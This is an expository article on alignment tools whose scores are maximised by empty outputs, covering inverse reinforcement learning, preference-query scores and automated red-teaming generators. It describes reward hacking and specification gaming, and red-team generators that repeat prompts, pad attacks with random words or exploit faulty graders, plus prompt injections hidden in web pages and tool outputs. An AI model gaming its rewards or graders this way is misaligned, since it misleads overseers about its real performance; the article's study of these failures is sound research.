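# Alignment tools whose scores are maximised by empty outputs

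## What a vacuous solution is and why alignment tools invite it

A robot can learn what a person wants by showing them several ways of doing a task and asking which they prefer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that a popular formula for choosing the most informative question gives the highest score to a question whose options are all identical.

The answer to such a question carries no information. The formula is one of many that researchers have written for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. An *alignment tool* is a method or model for learning what people want from an AI system, or for testing, explaining, monitoring or correcting one. Some of these tools choose questions, while others write test prompts, describe what part of a neural network does, or try to determine from a model's internal numbers whether it represents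 a statement as true.

Nobody can directly measure how much insight an explanation gives, so the builder of a tool picks something computable, called the *auxiliary objective*, for the tool to maximise instead. The robot was meant to learn a person's preferences, but its auxiliary objective was, roughly, how much of the space of possible preferences an answer would rule out on average.

A *vacuous solution* is an output that gets the best possible score, or nearly, but does nothing to serve the tool's purpose. Formally, an output z with score S(z) and value V(z) to that purpose is vacuous if S(z) is within a small margin of the maximum of S and V(z) = 0, where zero means no help.

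We usually can't measure V, which is why we use S. But we know V without measuring it for a *null output*, which is one made without using the thing the tool should inform us about, such as a constant, a random string or a copy of the input. If someone describes a neuron without ever looking at it, the description may be right by luck, but we learn nothing about the neuron from it. So if a null output scores near the maximum on S, we have found a vacuous solution without measuring V.

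How bad this is depends on how the useful outputs score compared with the empty one. If the empty output alone has the highest score, a better search makes the tool worse. If it ties with useful outputs, the result depends on where the search began or how the software breaks ties, and a second criterion may be enough to fix that. The empty output can also score slightly below the best useful one but be much easier to reach. Suppose a fixed sentence scores 0.95, a good explanation scores 0.98, and every small change to the fixed sentence lowers its score. A training process that moves by small improvements will probably stop at the fixed sentence, even though the explanation scores higher.

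### The oldest example: a reward of zero

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can, using a reward function that assigns a number to each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses driving as an example. Writing down every rule of good driving, with a weight for how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, is hopeless, but recordings of people driving are easy to get.

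Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its standard form. There is a finite set of states, and each action moves the agent between states with known probabilities, which fill a matrix P. A discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent always takes action 1. That behaviour is optimal for a list of rewards R exactly when, for every other action 2,

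(P₁ − P₂)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. Here I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R turns the rewards into long-run values: what each state is worth to an agent that goes on behaving as observed. Multiplying by P₁ − P₂ then gives the advantage of landing where action 1 leads over landing where action 2 leads. If that advantage is never negative, the agent has no reason to change.

If R = 0, the left side is zero, so the condition holds whatever the agent did. Every option earns the agent zero, so none is better than the one it took, and a reward of zero "explains" every possible demonstration. Any other constant reward does the same.

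An example with two rooms and two actions is enough to show the problem. "Go left" puts the robot in the left room and "go right" puts it in the right room, wherever it starts. We watch a robot that always goes right, and set the discount factor γ to 0.9. The matrix condition then requires only that the reward in the right room be at least as high as the reward in the left.

| Reward (left, right) | Value of left room | Value of right room | Advantage of going right | Explains "always right"? | Explains "always left"? |
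|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 9 | 10 | 1 | yes | no |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 | no | yes |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| (5, 5) | 50 | 50 | 0 | yes | yes |

The values are for a robot that keeps going right. The sensible reward (0, 1) and the empty reward (0, 0) both satisfy the condition, so the condition alone does not distinguish between them.

Ng and Russell addressed this problem by adding preferences among the rewards that pass. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the two terms that express these preferences. The first favours rewards under which the observed action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, summed over states. The second subtracts a penalty, λ times the total size of the rewards, to keep the answer simple. A cap on each reward stops the margin from growing without limit.

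With a cap of 1, the score for the two rooms is 2(right − left) − λ(|left| + |right|). The reward (−1, 1) scores 4 − 2λ and the zero reward scores 0. At λ = 0.5, (−1, 1) scores 3, so the empty answer is not a maximum. At λ = 3, it scores −2, and every other nonzero reward also scores below 0. A heavy enough penalty is therefore worse than the tie, because it makes the empty output the only maximum. The threshold here is λ = 2, and Zhu and colleagues derive the general one. They advise setting λ just below it to get the simplest reward that is still meaningful.

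With a suitable λ, the method works. On a 16-by-16 grid, Zhu and colleagues recovered a reward whose cosine similarity to the true one was 0.85, where a random guess would give about 0, and the behaviour it implied matched the optimal action in 94% of states. But the solution is again an all-zero reward when the demonstrations conflict. If our robot goes right in the morning and left in the afternoon, only equal rewards satisfy both conditions, and any penalty pushes them to zero. Zhu and colleagues warn that this can happen with animals and people who pursue one subgoal after another. Their remedy is to split the record and fit each stretch separately.

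More data doesn't rule out the zero reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner watch the same agent in many environments that the learner chooses. A few well-chosen environments determine the reward up to scale and an added constant, which is the best possible result, but the zero reward still fits the agent's behaviour in all of them. Amin and Singh therefore exclude it by definition: an algorithm succeeds if it recovers every reward that is not constant, and it may output anything for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. This seems reasonable, since an indifferent agent could behave in any way, including exactly like one with strong preferences.

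Other researchers changed the assumption about the agent. In *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020) give the learner's policy a preference for some spread in behaviour, so that constant rewards no longer explain what an expert does. The familiar version adds a bonus for randomness. An agent with zero reward would then choose between the rooms with equal probability, so ten moves to the right in a row would have a probability of 1 in 1,024 and the demonstration would be evidence against zero reward.

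That works as long as we know how the agent turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption because people depart from rationality in systematic ways. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which converts rewards into behaviour with whatever biases the person has. The zero reward is then a solution again, because it fits anyone's behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the observed behaviour.

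Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation makes matters worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. The empty pair needs hardly more than a description of the behaviour itself, which every explanation has to contain in some form, while an account that separates a person's biases from their wishes needs more. An account in which the person has exactly opposite wishes, and reliably fails to fulfil them, is about as simple as the reasonable one. They concede that the argument depends on the programming language, because one could design a language that makes the reasonable account short. They conclude that someone has to supply assumptions about what counts as rational, and that observation alone will never provide them.

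### How this differs from Goodhart's law

Most discussion of how scores fail starts from Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased as follows: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus an error, so selecting strongly for a high measure also selects for large errors. This does little damage if the errors are normally distributed, but if extreme errors are common enough, further optimisation can make results worse by the goal itself, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls "strong Goodhart".

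The same account is standard for language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says that a high score goes with real quality early in training, but that strong optimisation later drives the model towards kinds of output that the evaluator rarely encountered. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sketches the typical curve, in which the true reward rises with the proxy at first, then collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

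If a proxy starts out good, predicting when it will fail requires facts about the world, such as how its errors are distributed and how strong the optimisation is. A vacuous solution can be predicted without these facts. For example, one line of algebra shows that the zero reward satisfies Ng and Russell's condition whatever the demonstrations are.

The other difference is in how ties are treated. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks at least one pair of behaviours in strictly the opposite order to the true reward. One of their examples is a robot that cleans three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's proxy scored every room 0, all behaviours would tie, so no strict reversal could occur and the definition would count the proxy as unhackable. Yet a robot that cleaned nothing would get the best possible score. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy "trivial"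 and set it aside, which is reasonable because they are asking when optimisation could make things worse.

If the robot may choose among all possible behaviours, including random mixtures of them, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank behaviours exactly as the true reward does and those that are constant. The constant case should worry anyone designing a score, because it achieves unhackability vacuously. There is a narrow exception. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theory, other unhackable proxies are guaranteed to exist when the set of behaviours is finite and meets a mild technical condition.

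The two kinds of failure overlap. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its subject as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without the intended outcome, and a vacuous solution fits that description. In the paper's best-known case, a game-playing agent earned reward for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course, and the optimal policy became to circle and hit the same blocks for ever. Someone who compared the total reward for circling with the total for finishing the race could have predicted this before any training. Circling does nothing towards finishing the race, so it counts as vacuous, but it isn't a null output, because the boat has to steer by the course to keep hitting the blocks.

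A weak search can also hide a fault that is plain in the formula. Bıyık and colleagues point out that the question-choosing formula had worked well in practice because the search tended to get stuck on some other question before it reached the empty one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a similar problem, called extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy looks fine under weak optimisation and breaks without warning under strong optimisation. A builder who has only watched the tool run would find it hard to tell whether the formula is sound or the search is too weak to expose its fault.

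### Why alignment tools are exposed

Plenty of software maximises a score without this problem. A classifier that gives the same answer every time gets 50% on a balanced two-way test, which is plainly a bad score because the test comes with correct answers. Alignment tools mostly lack correct answers to check against. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) draws this contrast for explanations, noting that a model's accuracy can be compared with a ground truth, while there is no clear consensus on how to evaluate explainability. Wang and colleagues make the same point about truthfulness and safety, which are hard to define in simple algorithmic terms.

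So builders score a symptom of the quality they want. A good question has an answer that the asker can't predict, varied test prompts lie far apart from one another, and a good explanation lets its reader predict what the model will do. But useless outputs can have these properties too. Nobody can predict the choice between two identical options, random strings lie far apart, and an "explanation" that just states the model's answer makes that answer very easy to predict.

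More data won't necessarily break such ties, just as it didn't for the zero reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found that several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data, whether the data are demonstrations or comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises the same concern about explanations of neural networks, since incompatible explanations can reach the same score unless the task singles one out. Some scores hardly depend on what the explanation is about. When Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, made massive changes to the concept labels behind descriptions of neurons, many commonly used scores did not change.

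## Choosing questions to ask people about their preferences

Suppose a household robot has to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. In the method that Bıyık and colleagues studied, the robot learns by repeating a short loop. It starts with a belief, which gives a probability to every reward function the owner might have. The reward of a movement is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from obstacles, so the belief is a distribution over the weights, written ω. The robot then shows the owner K movements, called trajectories, and the owner picks one. After each such query it updates the belief by Bayes' rule,

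new belief in ω ∝ P(answer | query, ω) × old belief in ω,

and searches for the next query.

The update needs a model of how people choose. The usual model makes the chance of picking a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its reward. Under this model, a person almost always picks a much better option, but chooses at random between equally good ones. The robot plans only one question ahead, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. So how well it learns depends heavily on the score it uses to pick each question.

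### Volume removal

The popular score was *volume removal*. Think of the belief as a volume of 1. When an answer q arrives, multiply the belief in each ω by the probability that a person with those weights would give that answer, and don't rescale the result. What remains is p(q), the overall probability of answer q, so the answer has removed 1 − p(q). Answer q arrives with probability p(q), so the query removes on average

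Σ p(q)(1 − p(q)) = 1 − Σ p(q)².

The sum of squares is at its minimum, 1/K, when all K answers are equally likely, so no query can score above 1 − 1/K. If the K trajectories are identical, the choice model gives each answer a probability of 1/K whatever the person wants, so the query gets the maximum score.

This is Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper, but the printed proof squares the probabilities before averaging over ω, when it should average first. Identical options reach the bound either way, but a question that perfectly separates two kinds of people would score 0 in the printed version. The robot averages first when it computes the score from a sample of weights, so that question also reaches the bound. The 2019 theorem calls identical options "the" global solution. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) reprint the proof in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*,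 but correctly call them "a" global solution, because useful questions can score just as high.

A case with two options shows the tie. Suppose half of all owners want a fast robot and half want a slow one. The last column gives the mutual information between the answer and the owner's wishes, which is how much we expect to learn about those wishes from the answer.

| Query | Fast owners pick option 1 | Slow owners pick option 1 | Volume removal | Mutual information |
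|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical options | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Perfectly separating | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| Useful but lopsided | 90% | 30% | 0.48 | 0.30 bits |

The lopsided query shows that the empty question can outscore other questions, not just tie with them. Few useful questions divide the expected answers exactly in half, and all the others score below the empty question.

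Questions that are almost empty also score well. If the robot treats all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely, volume removal favours asking whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1. That question splits the possible speeds in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart.

### Subtracting the person's uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with mutual information, which they write as a difference:

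I = H(answer) − average over ω of H(answer | ω).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for a fair coin. H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will choose. The subtracted term is the person's own uncertainty, or how unpredictable their choice remains once we know exactly what they want. A good question has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person finds obvious.

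With K identical options, the robot's uncertainty is log₂K bits. Knowing the person's wishes, ω, doesn't help predict the choice, so the person's uncertainty is also log₂K, and the score, which is the difference between the two, is 0. Mutual information is never negative, so this is the lowest possible score, and the empty query moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Any other question whose answer doesn't depend on ω also scores 0. The new score takes about as much computing as the old one.

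Bıyık and colleagues compared the scores by simulating 100 people with random reward functions in each of four environments: an abstract dynamical system, a driving task, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches past obstacles. In all four, the learned weights approached the true ones in fewer questions with mutual information than with volume removal. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. By that measure, mutual information was clearly better than volume removal but only slightly better than choosing questions at random, which suggests that volume removal did worse than random choice.

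A user study followed, with 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real robot arm. Each participant first ranked the features of the task, to keep their answers consistent, and then answered 30 questions. Half the questions were chosen using each score and they appeared in random order, without the participants knowing which were which. Participants rated the mutual-information questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported less often that they couldn't tell the options apart in these questions, significantly so for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). At the end of those two tasks, they compared a trajectory optimised for each learned reward and preferred the one from mutual information (p < 0.05). The samples are small, but the results are all in the direction expected from the algebra.

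If the choice model is wrong about which differences people can see, the repair will make the robot subtract the wrong amount. Bıyık and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their approach.

### How a weak search hid the fault

Volume removal had worked in practice because the search tended to stop at local optima instead of the empty question. Local optima are questions that score higher than all nearby ones but not the highest overall, and these were often informative. Bıyık (2022) writes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that volume removal works "not despite the local optima, but thanks to them".

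The formula suggests another reason why a search over pairs of options may not end at an identical pair. A pair gets the top score whenever the robot assigns each answer a probability of 0.5. Swapping the two options turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.3, so gradually changing a pair into its reverse must pass through 0.5. Balanced pairs are therefore common, and identical pairs are only a tiny fraction of them. A search from a random starting point will probably reach a balanced pair of different options first, and no move from there can raise the score.

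On either account, the robots' protection came from the search rather than the score. A builder could lose that protection without changing the formula, by improving the search or limiting it to small variations on one trajectory. The comparison of the two scores had similar protection. To save time, the researchers picked queries from a fixed pool of 500,000 random ones, which would hardly ever pair two identical trajectories. Volume removal still produced several pairs that participants couldn't tell apart.

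Volume removal also had a mathematical guarantee, which may have made it look safer than it was. A robot that chooses one question at a time removes nearly as much volume as the best possible plan would. But Bıyık and colleagues noted in 2020 that this volume belongs to the belief before rescaling, so the guarantee is little evidence of learning. Ten questions that each offer two identical options would shrink the volume to 1/1,024 of its original size and leave the rescaled belief unchanged. The 2019 paper had claimed a similar guarantee for mutual information. The 2020 paper drops that claim because mutual information lacks a technical property that the proof needs.

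### Other repairs

A milder remedy keeps volume removal but lets people answer "About Equal". The choice model then includes the smallest difference people can notice. At the setting used in the simulations, a person shown two identical trajectories answers "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. Volume removal gives this empty query a score of 0.64, and the upper bound for three answers is 0.67. The empty query therefore no longer has the maximum score, but its score is within 4% of the bound. The extra answer improved volume removal considerably in the simulations, though learning was still faster with mutual information.

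Other methods start from reward functions and then find trajectories to show. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for learning from preferences, includes two of them. The disagreement method looks for two plausible sets of reward weights that disagree, and shows the person the best trajectory under each. The regret method picks two sets such that a person with one would lose a lot of reward if the robot optimised for the other. If both sets lead to the same trajectory, the regret is zero, so identical options again score lowest. Regret is a better fit than mutual information when the goal is to find good behaviour, because it ignores differences in the weights that never change what the robot should do, which mutual information includes.

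Bıyık and colleagues also proposed subtracting a penalty from each question's mutual information, for example to account for the person's time. The robot stops asking when even the best question has a negative total. An empty question has a negative total, so the robot would stop rather than ask it. This works only if the score has already been repaired. If we subtract a penalty of 0.1 from volume removal, a pair of identical options still scores 0.4, and the robot never stops asking.

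Even with a sound score, a set of questions can provide little information as a whole. Robots sometimes prepare questions in batches so that the user doesn't have to wait. Bıyık and colleagues note that choosing the few highest-scoring questions gives a batch of almost identical ones, so answering one makes most of the others redundant. The usual remedy is to select for variety as well as score.

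Variety within a pair also matters. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) describes a method that asks people to compare pairs of candidate solutions to problems such as route planning. It chooses the pairs using an estimate of each solution's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. Without a step to force variety, 98.3% of its pairs contained two similar solutions, and people were indifferent in 8.0% of their answers. When the method first sorted solutions into clusters, indifference fell to 0.7%.

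### Questions whose answers are noisy

Identical options are a special case of a wider fault, which is that a score based only on the robot's uncertainty about the answer will be high for any unpredictable question, even if the uncertainty is unrelated to what we want to learn. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that is trying to learn someone's taste in films but asks about their favourite ice cream. The question has high entropy because the system can't predict the answer, but it learns nothing about the person's taste in films from the reply.

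Their system uses a language model to play 20 Questions, in which the player has to identify a hidden target. They illustrate the scoring with a game in which the player already knows that the target is a man born in the 20th century:

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty left if we knew the person | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
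| Is this person an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

If we rank questions only by how uncertain their answers are, the question about metal comes far above the one about artists, though we expect to learn fifteen times as much from the artist question.

A designer can start from mutual information and still end up with this fault. If we assume that a person's answer is certain once we know what they want, the term subtracted in mutual information is always zero, so the score is just the uncertainty about the answer. Choudhury and colleagues found this assumption in five earlier methods for language models. One is *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025), which derives its clarifying questions from expected information gain.

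The assumption does more harm when answers are noisier. Choudhury and colleagues tested six language models in a guessing game with three kinds of target: animals, celebrities and things. Averaged over these 18 combinations, models that were only prompted to ask good questions found the target 30% of the time. Choosing questions by answer uncertainty alone raised this to 58%, and using the full mutual information raised it to 71%. Mutual information was the best of the three methods in every combination. Answer uncertainty alone still helped a lot because most questions in this game have clear answers. But when the task was to learn the film tastes of 200 simulated users, where answers are much less predictable, it did no better than the plain prompt.

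The case for keeping the subtraction is strong, because it requires no extra calls to the language model. But the language model also estimates how noisy each answer would be. Suppose it confidently predicts that fans of horror films like vanilla and fans of musicals like chocolate. The ice-cream question would then look informative, and mutual information would select it. An irrelevant question is guaranteed a score of zero only if the model of the person treats the answer as unrelated to their taste in films.

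### Newer methods for choosing questions

Methods from 2025 and 2026 range from scores with no empty maximum to scores that come close to the old one.

*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) builds comparisons from scratch using the full mutual information. It derives that the midpoint between the two options should be the current best guess of what the user wants. Two identical options at that point would also meet this condition, but the mutual information excludes them because it subtracts the person's uncertainty.

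In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), an agent playing a version of Battleship asks yes-or-no questions about a hidden board. The scoring formula gives every answer the same probability ε of being wrong and subtracts the uncertainty that these errors cause. A question with the same answer on every possible board scores zero. The subtraction is the same for every question, so it never changes their order. The method instead avoids ice-cream questions by translating each question into a function that returns a definite yes or no for any board. A vaguely worded question that the answerer would often misread still gets the same deduction as a clear one.

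*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) presents a method for design problems with conflicting goals that comes closer to repeating the original mistake. The method chooses pairs of designs for a decision-maker to compare. It samples many possible sets of preferences, finds the fraction p that favours design A, and scores the pair by the smaller of p and 1 − p. For pairs, this has the same form as volume removal, as a rewriting in Bıyık's thesis shows. But here each sampled set of preferences counts entirely for one design or the other. Identical designs therefore score zero, while two almost identical designs can divide the samples evenly and get the maximum score. By Burnat's own formula, a comparison gives almost no information when the decision-maker is nearly indifferent.

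A later step in QUIVER limits the damage by estimating the expected information per unit of cost before asking a question. It can then choose to test another design or ask a richer question about how much one goal would have to change to make the two designs equally good. This can stop the method from asking a nearly empty question, but can't supply a better pair. In tests with simulated decision-makers, QUIVER had the lowest final regret of the methods compared on the harder problems, with a 25% improvement over the baselines. There is no sign that the weakness did much harm in these tests, although simulated decision-makers don't get tired of near-identical choices.

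Chatbots face a related choice about which question to ask when a request is ambiguous, such as "Recommend some coffee shops". *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has several language models answer the request and measures how much their answers disagree. For each candidate clarifying question, it simulates a user's reply, has the models answer again, and scores the question by how much the disagreement falls. An irrelevant question should get a low score because it should leave the disagreement roughly unchanged.

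CLAIM's formula has nearly the opposite weakness. It gives the maximum score to any question after which all the models agree, whether or not they agree on something the user wanted. For example, "Shall I just name the largest chain?" could get the maximum score if the simulated reply is "yes". Mutual information would also account for what happens if the user says no, whereas CLAIM's formula uses only the one simulated reply. In practice, the candidate questions come from a model that tries to ask about missing details and proposes only a few. That may well keep leading questions out, but the protection again comes from the search rather than the formula.

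Comparing a score with random choice can reveal a problem without any algebra. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) did this for the pairs of responses that people or graders compare when developers train language models on preferences. It tested a method that selected pairs by the model's uncertainty and then by the gap in reward between the two responses. Random selection performed competitively with the same budget. A builder who reports only that a model improved after asking "informative" questions therefore hasn't shown that the score contributed anything. The result doesn't show that empty outputs maximise the score, since random pairs from a good model may already be informative.

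## Generating varied test prompts for red-teaming

Before releasing a language model, developers try to make it misbehave so they can fix the faults they find. This practice, red-teaming, is slow and expensive when people write all the test prompts, so researchers also train a second language model, a *red-team generator*, to write them. The generator sends a prompt to the target model, an automatic grader scores the reply for harm, and reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to write prompts like the high-scoring ones. Researchers usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of prompts whose replies the grader marks as misbehaviour.

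Training a prompt generator on success alone leads it to repeat one successful prompt, which reveals only one fault. Rewarding variety pushes it towards unrelated prompts that all fail and so reveal no faults.

### Why a reward for success yields one prompt

The standard objective has two parts. For a prompt x that draws the reply y, the generator π maximises the average of

R(y) − β log(π(x)/π_ref(x)).

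R(y) is the grader's score. The second part keeps the prompts close to natural text by penalising the generator for moving away from π_ref, an ordinary language model used as a reference.

Without the penalty, the average is highest when the generator always writes its best prompt. The penalty changes the ideal generator to one that writes each prompt with a probability proportional to π_ref(x) exp(R/β). *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) sets β to 0.001. A developer would want to see both a prompt that scores 0.96 and one that scores 0.95, but at that setting the exponential term is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times larger for the first.

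The collapse is visible in the printed samples, where seven of the nine prompts from plain reinforcement learning are the same question. A larger β made the prompts more varied but less successful. The first copy of a successful prompt reveals a fault, but later copies are vacuous because they get the full reward and add nothing.

Hong and colleagues also tested a method that rewards variety in the target's replies. Eight of the nine prompts printed for this method are versions of one question. Language models generate text partly at random, so asking the same question repeatedly is enough to get varied replies.

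### The curiosity-driven objective

Their own method rewards the generator for prompts unlike those it has already written. It adds three terms to the standard objective, and each of the five resulting terms would have a useless solution if it were the only one:

| Term | What it rewards | Best solution for this term alone |
|---|---|---|
| Success, R(y) | A reply that the grader marks as harmful | One successful prompt, repeated |
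| Closeness to the reference model | Natural text | The reference model, unchanged |
| Entropy bonus, −λ log π(x) | Randomness in the generator | Every string equally likely |
| Word novelty | Few word sequences shared with earlier prompts | Strings of new words |
| Meaning novelty | Low embedding similarity to earlier prompts | Any text far from the earlier prompts |

An embedding is a vector that a separate model computes from a text, and *embedding distance* is how far apart two of these vectors are. Self-BLEU measures word novelty by scoring how many short word sequences a prompt shares with earlier prompts.

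In theory, the entropy bonus, with a weight of 0.01, reduces the 22,000-fold advantage to about 2.5-fold. In the experiments, it raised embedding diversity only slightly and left word diversity unchanged. The bonus does not depend on which prompts the generator has already written. Adding the novelty terms, which do depend on them, improved diversity considerably.

Each term in the full objective is meant to penalise useless solutions that the other terms would reward. The first five terms were not enough when the prompts had to look like user instructions, so Hong and colleagues added a sixth, a penalty from a classifier that recognises gibberish. They also warn that novelty will dominate the objective unless its weights are tuned.

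With these precautions, the method matched or beat plain reinforcement learning on success and produced more varied prompts by both measures. It also found 196 prompts that led a safety-trained Llama 2 chat model to give replies the grader marked as toxic.

### How padding raised the diversity score

The clearest documented case of an empty output raising a diversity score comes from OpenAI. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained generators about the size of GPT-3.5 to attack GPT-4 Turbo and found that a generator could easily increase its diversity score by adding arbitrary text to its attacks. Two copies of an attack with different random words added have different embeddings but test the same thing. The padding is a null output because writing it requires no knowledge of the target.

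They responded with a length penalty as part of a larger design. First, a language model produced a long list of goals, either from a few examples or from an existing collection of human red-teaming conversations. Each goal came with its own grader, a yes-or-no question that another model answers about the target's reply. A generator that repeats one attack would satisfy one grader and fail the rest. A further reward kept each first attempt close to an example written for its goal, so that different goals would lead to different attacks.

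The attacks still tended to follow one pattern with the topic swapped. Beutel and colleagues therefore let the generator make several attempts at each goal, five in training and ten in testing, and rewarded each attempt for differing from the most similar earlier one. They also changed how they measured the difference, by removing from each attack's embedding the directions in which the goals' embeddings vary. This leaves what they call the attack's style.

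As a toy example, let the first two coordinates of an embedding stand for topic and the third for style. Two attacks that use the same pattern on different topics might be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.5, so they look fairly different. Removing the topic coordinates turns both into (0, 0, 1), and the distance between them becomes zero. Padding can still work after this fix, because random words are mostly unrelated to the goals and would count as style.

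The main test used 654 goals that the generators had not seen in training. OpenAI's general moderation classifier decided whether an attack had succeeded.

| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Success | Success at the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, given one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 | not reported |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Curiosity-driven | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
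| Per-goal graders and examples | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| The same, with several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| The same, with topic removed | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.03 |

The model with the most varied attacks almost never succeeded. The curiosity-driven method was four times as diverse as plain reinforcement learning, but Beutel and colleagues write that its attacks look "fairly uniform to the human eye". Its success also varied greatly between training runs.

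By the first three measures, the multi-step methods offer the best compromise. However, each of the two did better on the kind of diversity that its training had rewarded, so these scores are weak evidence of other kinds of variety. The results are much worse in the last column, which is a more independent check. The generators made the target misbehave, but seldom in the way their goal specified.

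Beutel and colleagues trace this to the success reward, which averaged the scores from the per-goal grader and the moderation classifier. A generator could get half of the reward from the classifier alone, and the generators largely ignored the harder per-goal grader. In a second task, the attacks were instructions hidden in web pages or in the output of software tools. No general classifier can judge those, so the per-goal grader supplied the whole success reward. The trained generators met their assigned goals 32% to 42% of the time, and their attacks were nearly as varied as the untrained model's.

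### Adding rewards and multiplying them

Averaging two graders is a form of addition, and addition allows a high score on one term to make up for zero on another. Take three prompts with made-up scores between 0 and 1:

| Prompt | Success | Variety | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Copy of a known attack | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| New attack that sometimes works | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

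Under the sum, random text scores highest and the new attack, the only useful prompt, scores lowest. The new attack beats random text only if the weight on variety is less than 0.83 times the weight on success, and it beats the copy only if the weight on variety is more than 1.14 times the weight on success. Both conditions can't hold at once, so tuning the weights, as the curiosity-driven method requires, only changes which useless prompt scores highest in this case.

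When the scores are multiplied, random text scores zero and the new attack ranks first. There is also no weight to tune, because multiplying every variety score by the same constant doesn't change the ranking. Beutel and colleagues multiplied their main rewards so that the generator would pursue all of them. Some automated searches for safer training methods combine benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which is also zero if any score is zero.

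But the product doesn't stop padding. Suppose random words attached to the known attack raise its variety from 0.05 to 0.80 while its success stays at 0.90. Its product is then 0.72, compared with the new attack's 0.20. Only something like the length penalty can lower the padded attack's score. Beutel and colleagues limited OpenAI's penalty to a factor between 0.5 and 1, because rewards close to zero make training harder and they considered length less important than the other rewards. Even after the largest possible penalty, the padded attack would score 0.36, still above the new attack. The penalty also stops growing once an attack reaches a certain length, so padding beyond that point doesn't reduce the score further.

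It is unclear how often padding raised the reward in the actual training. The diversity factor depended on how an attack compared with the rest of its batch. An attack of average variety got 0.5, and a very repetitive one got close to zero. Padding that gave a very repetitive attack average variety could therefore have raised its reward many times over, while cutting it by at most half in other ways.

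Multiplication also can't correct a grader that is wrong. If the grader gives the reply to random text a success score of 0.90, the product is 0.90 and random text again gets the top score. Something like this happened in the attack on Llama 2. Hong and colleagues print four of the prompts they found, all harmless questions. One reply politely explains that a language model can't become a doctor, and the grader gave it a 94% probability of being toxic. The other three replies are similarly mild and scored between 51% and 88%. These scores seem to show a fault in the grader, not in the target. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that their generators could also succeed by finding weaknesses in either the grader or the target.

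Multiplying scores together also rewards only what those scores measure. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together at Microsoft. Their grading model multiplies scores for several criteria, so a response must meet more than one to score well. Fixed rules also set the prompt's score to zero if, for example, the attacker answers the harmful request itself instead of writing a prompt. These measures work against several kinds of empty output, but none of the criteria rewards variety, and the attacks became much less diverse during training. Two recent techniques for preventing this loss of diversity didn't resolve it.

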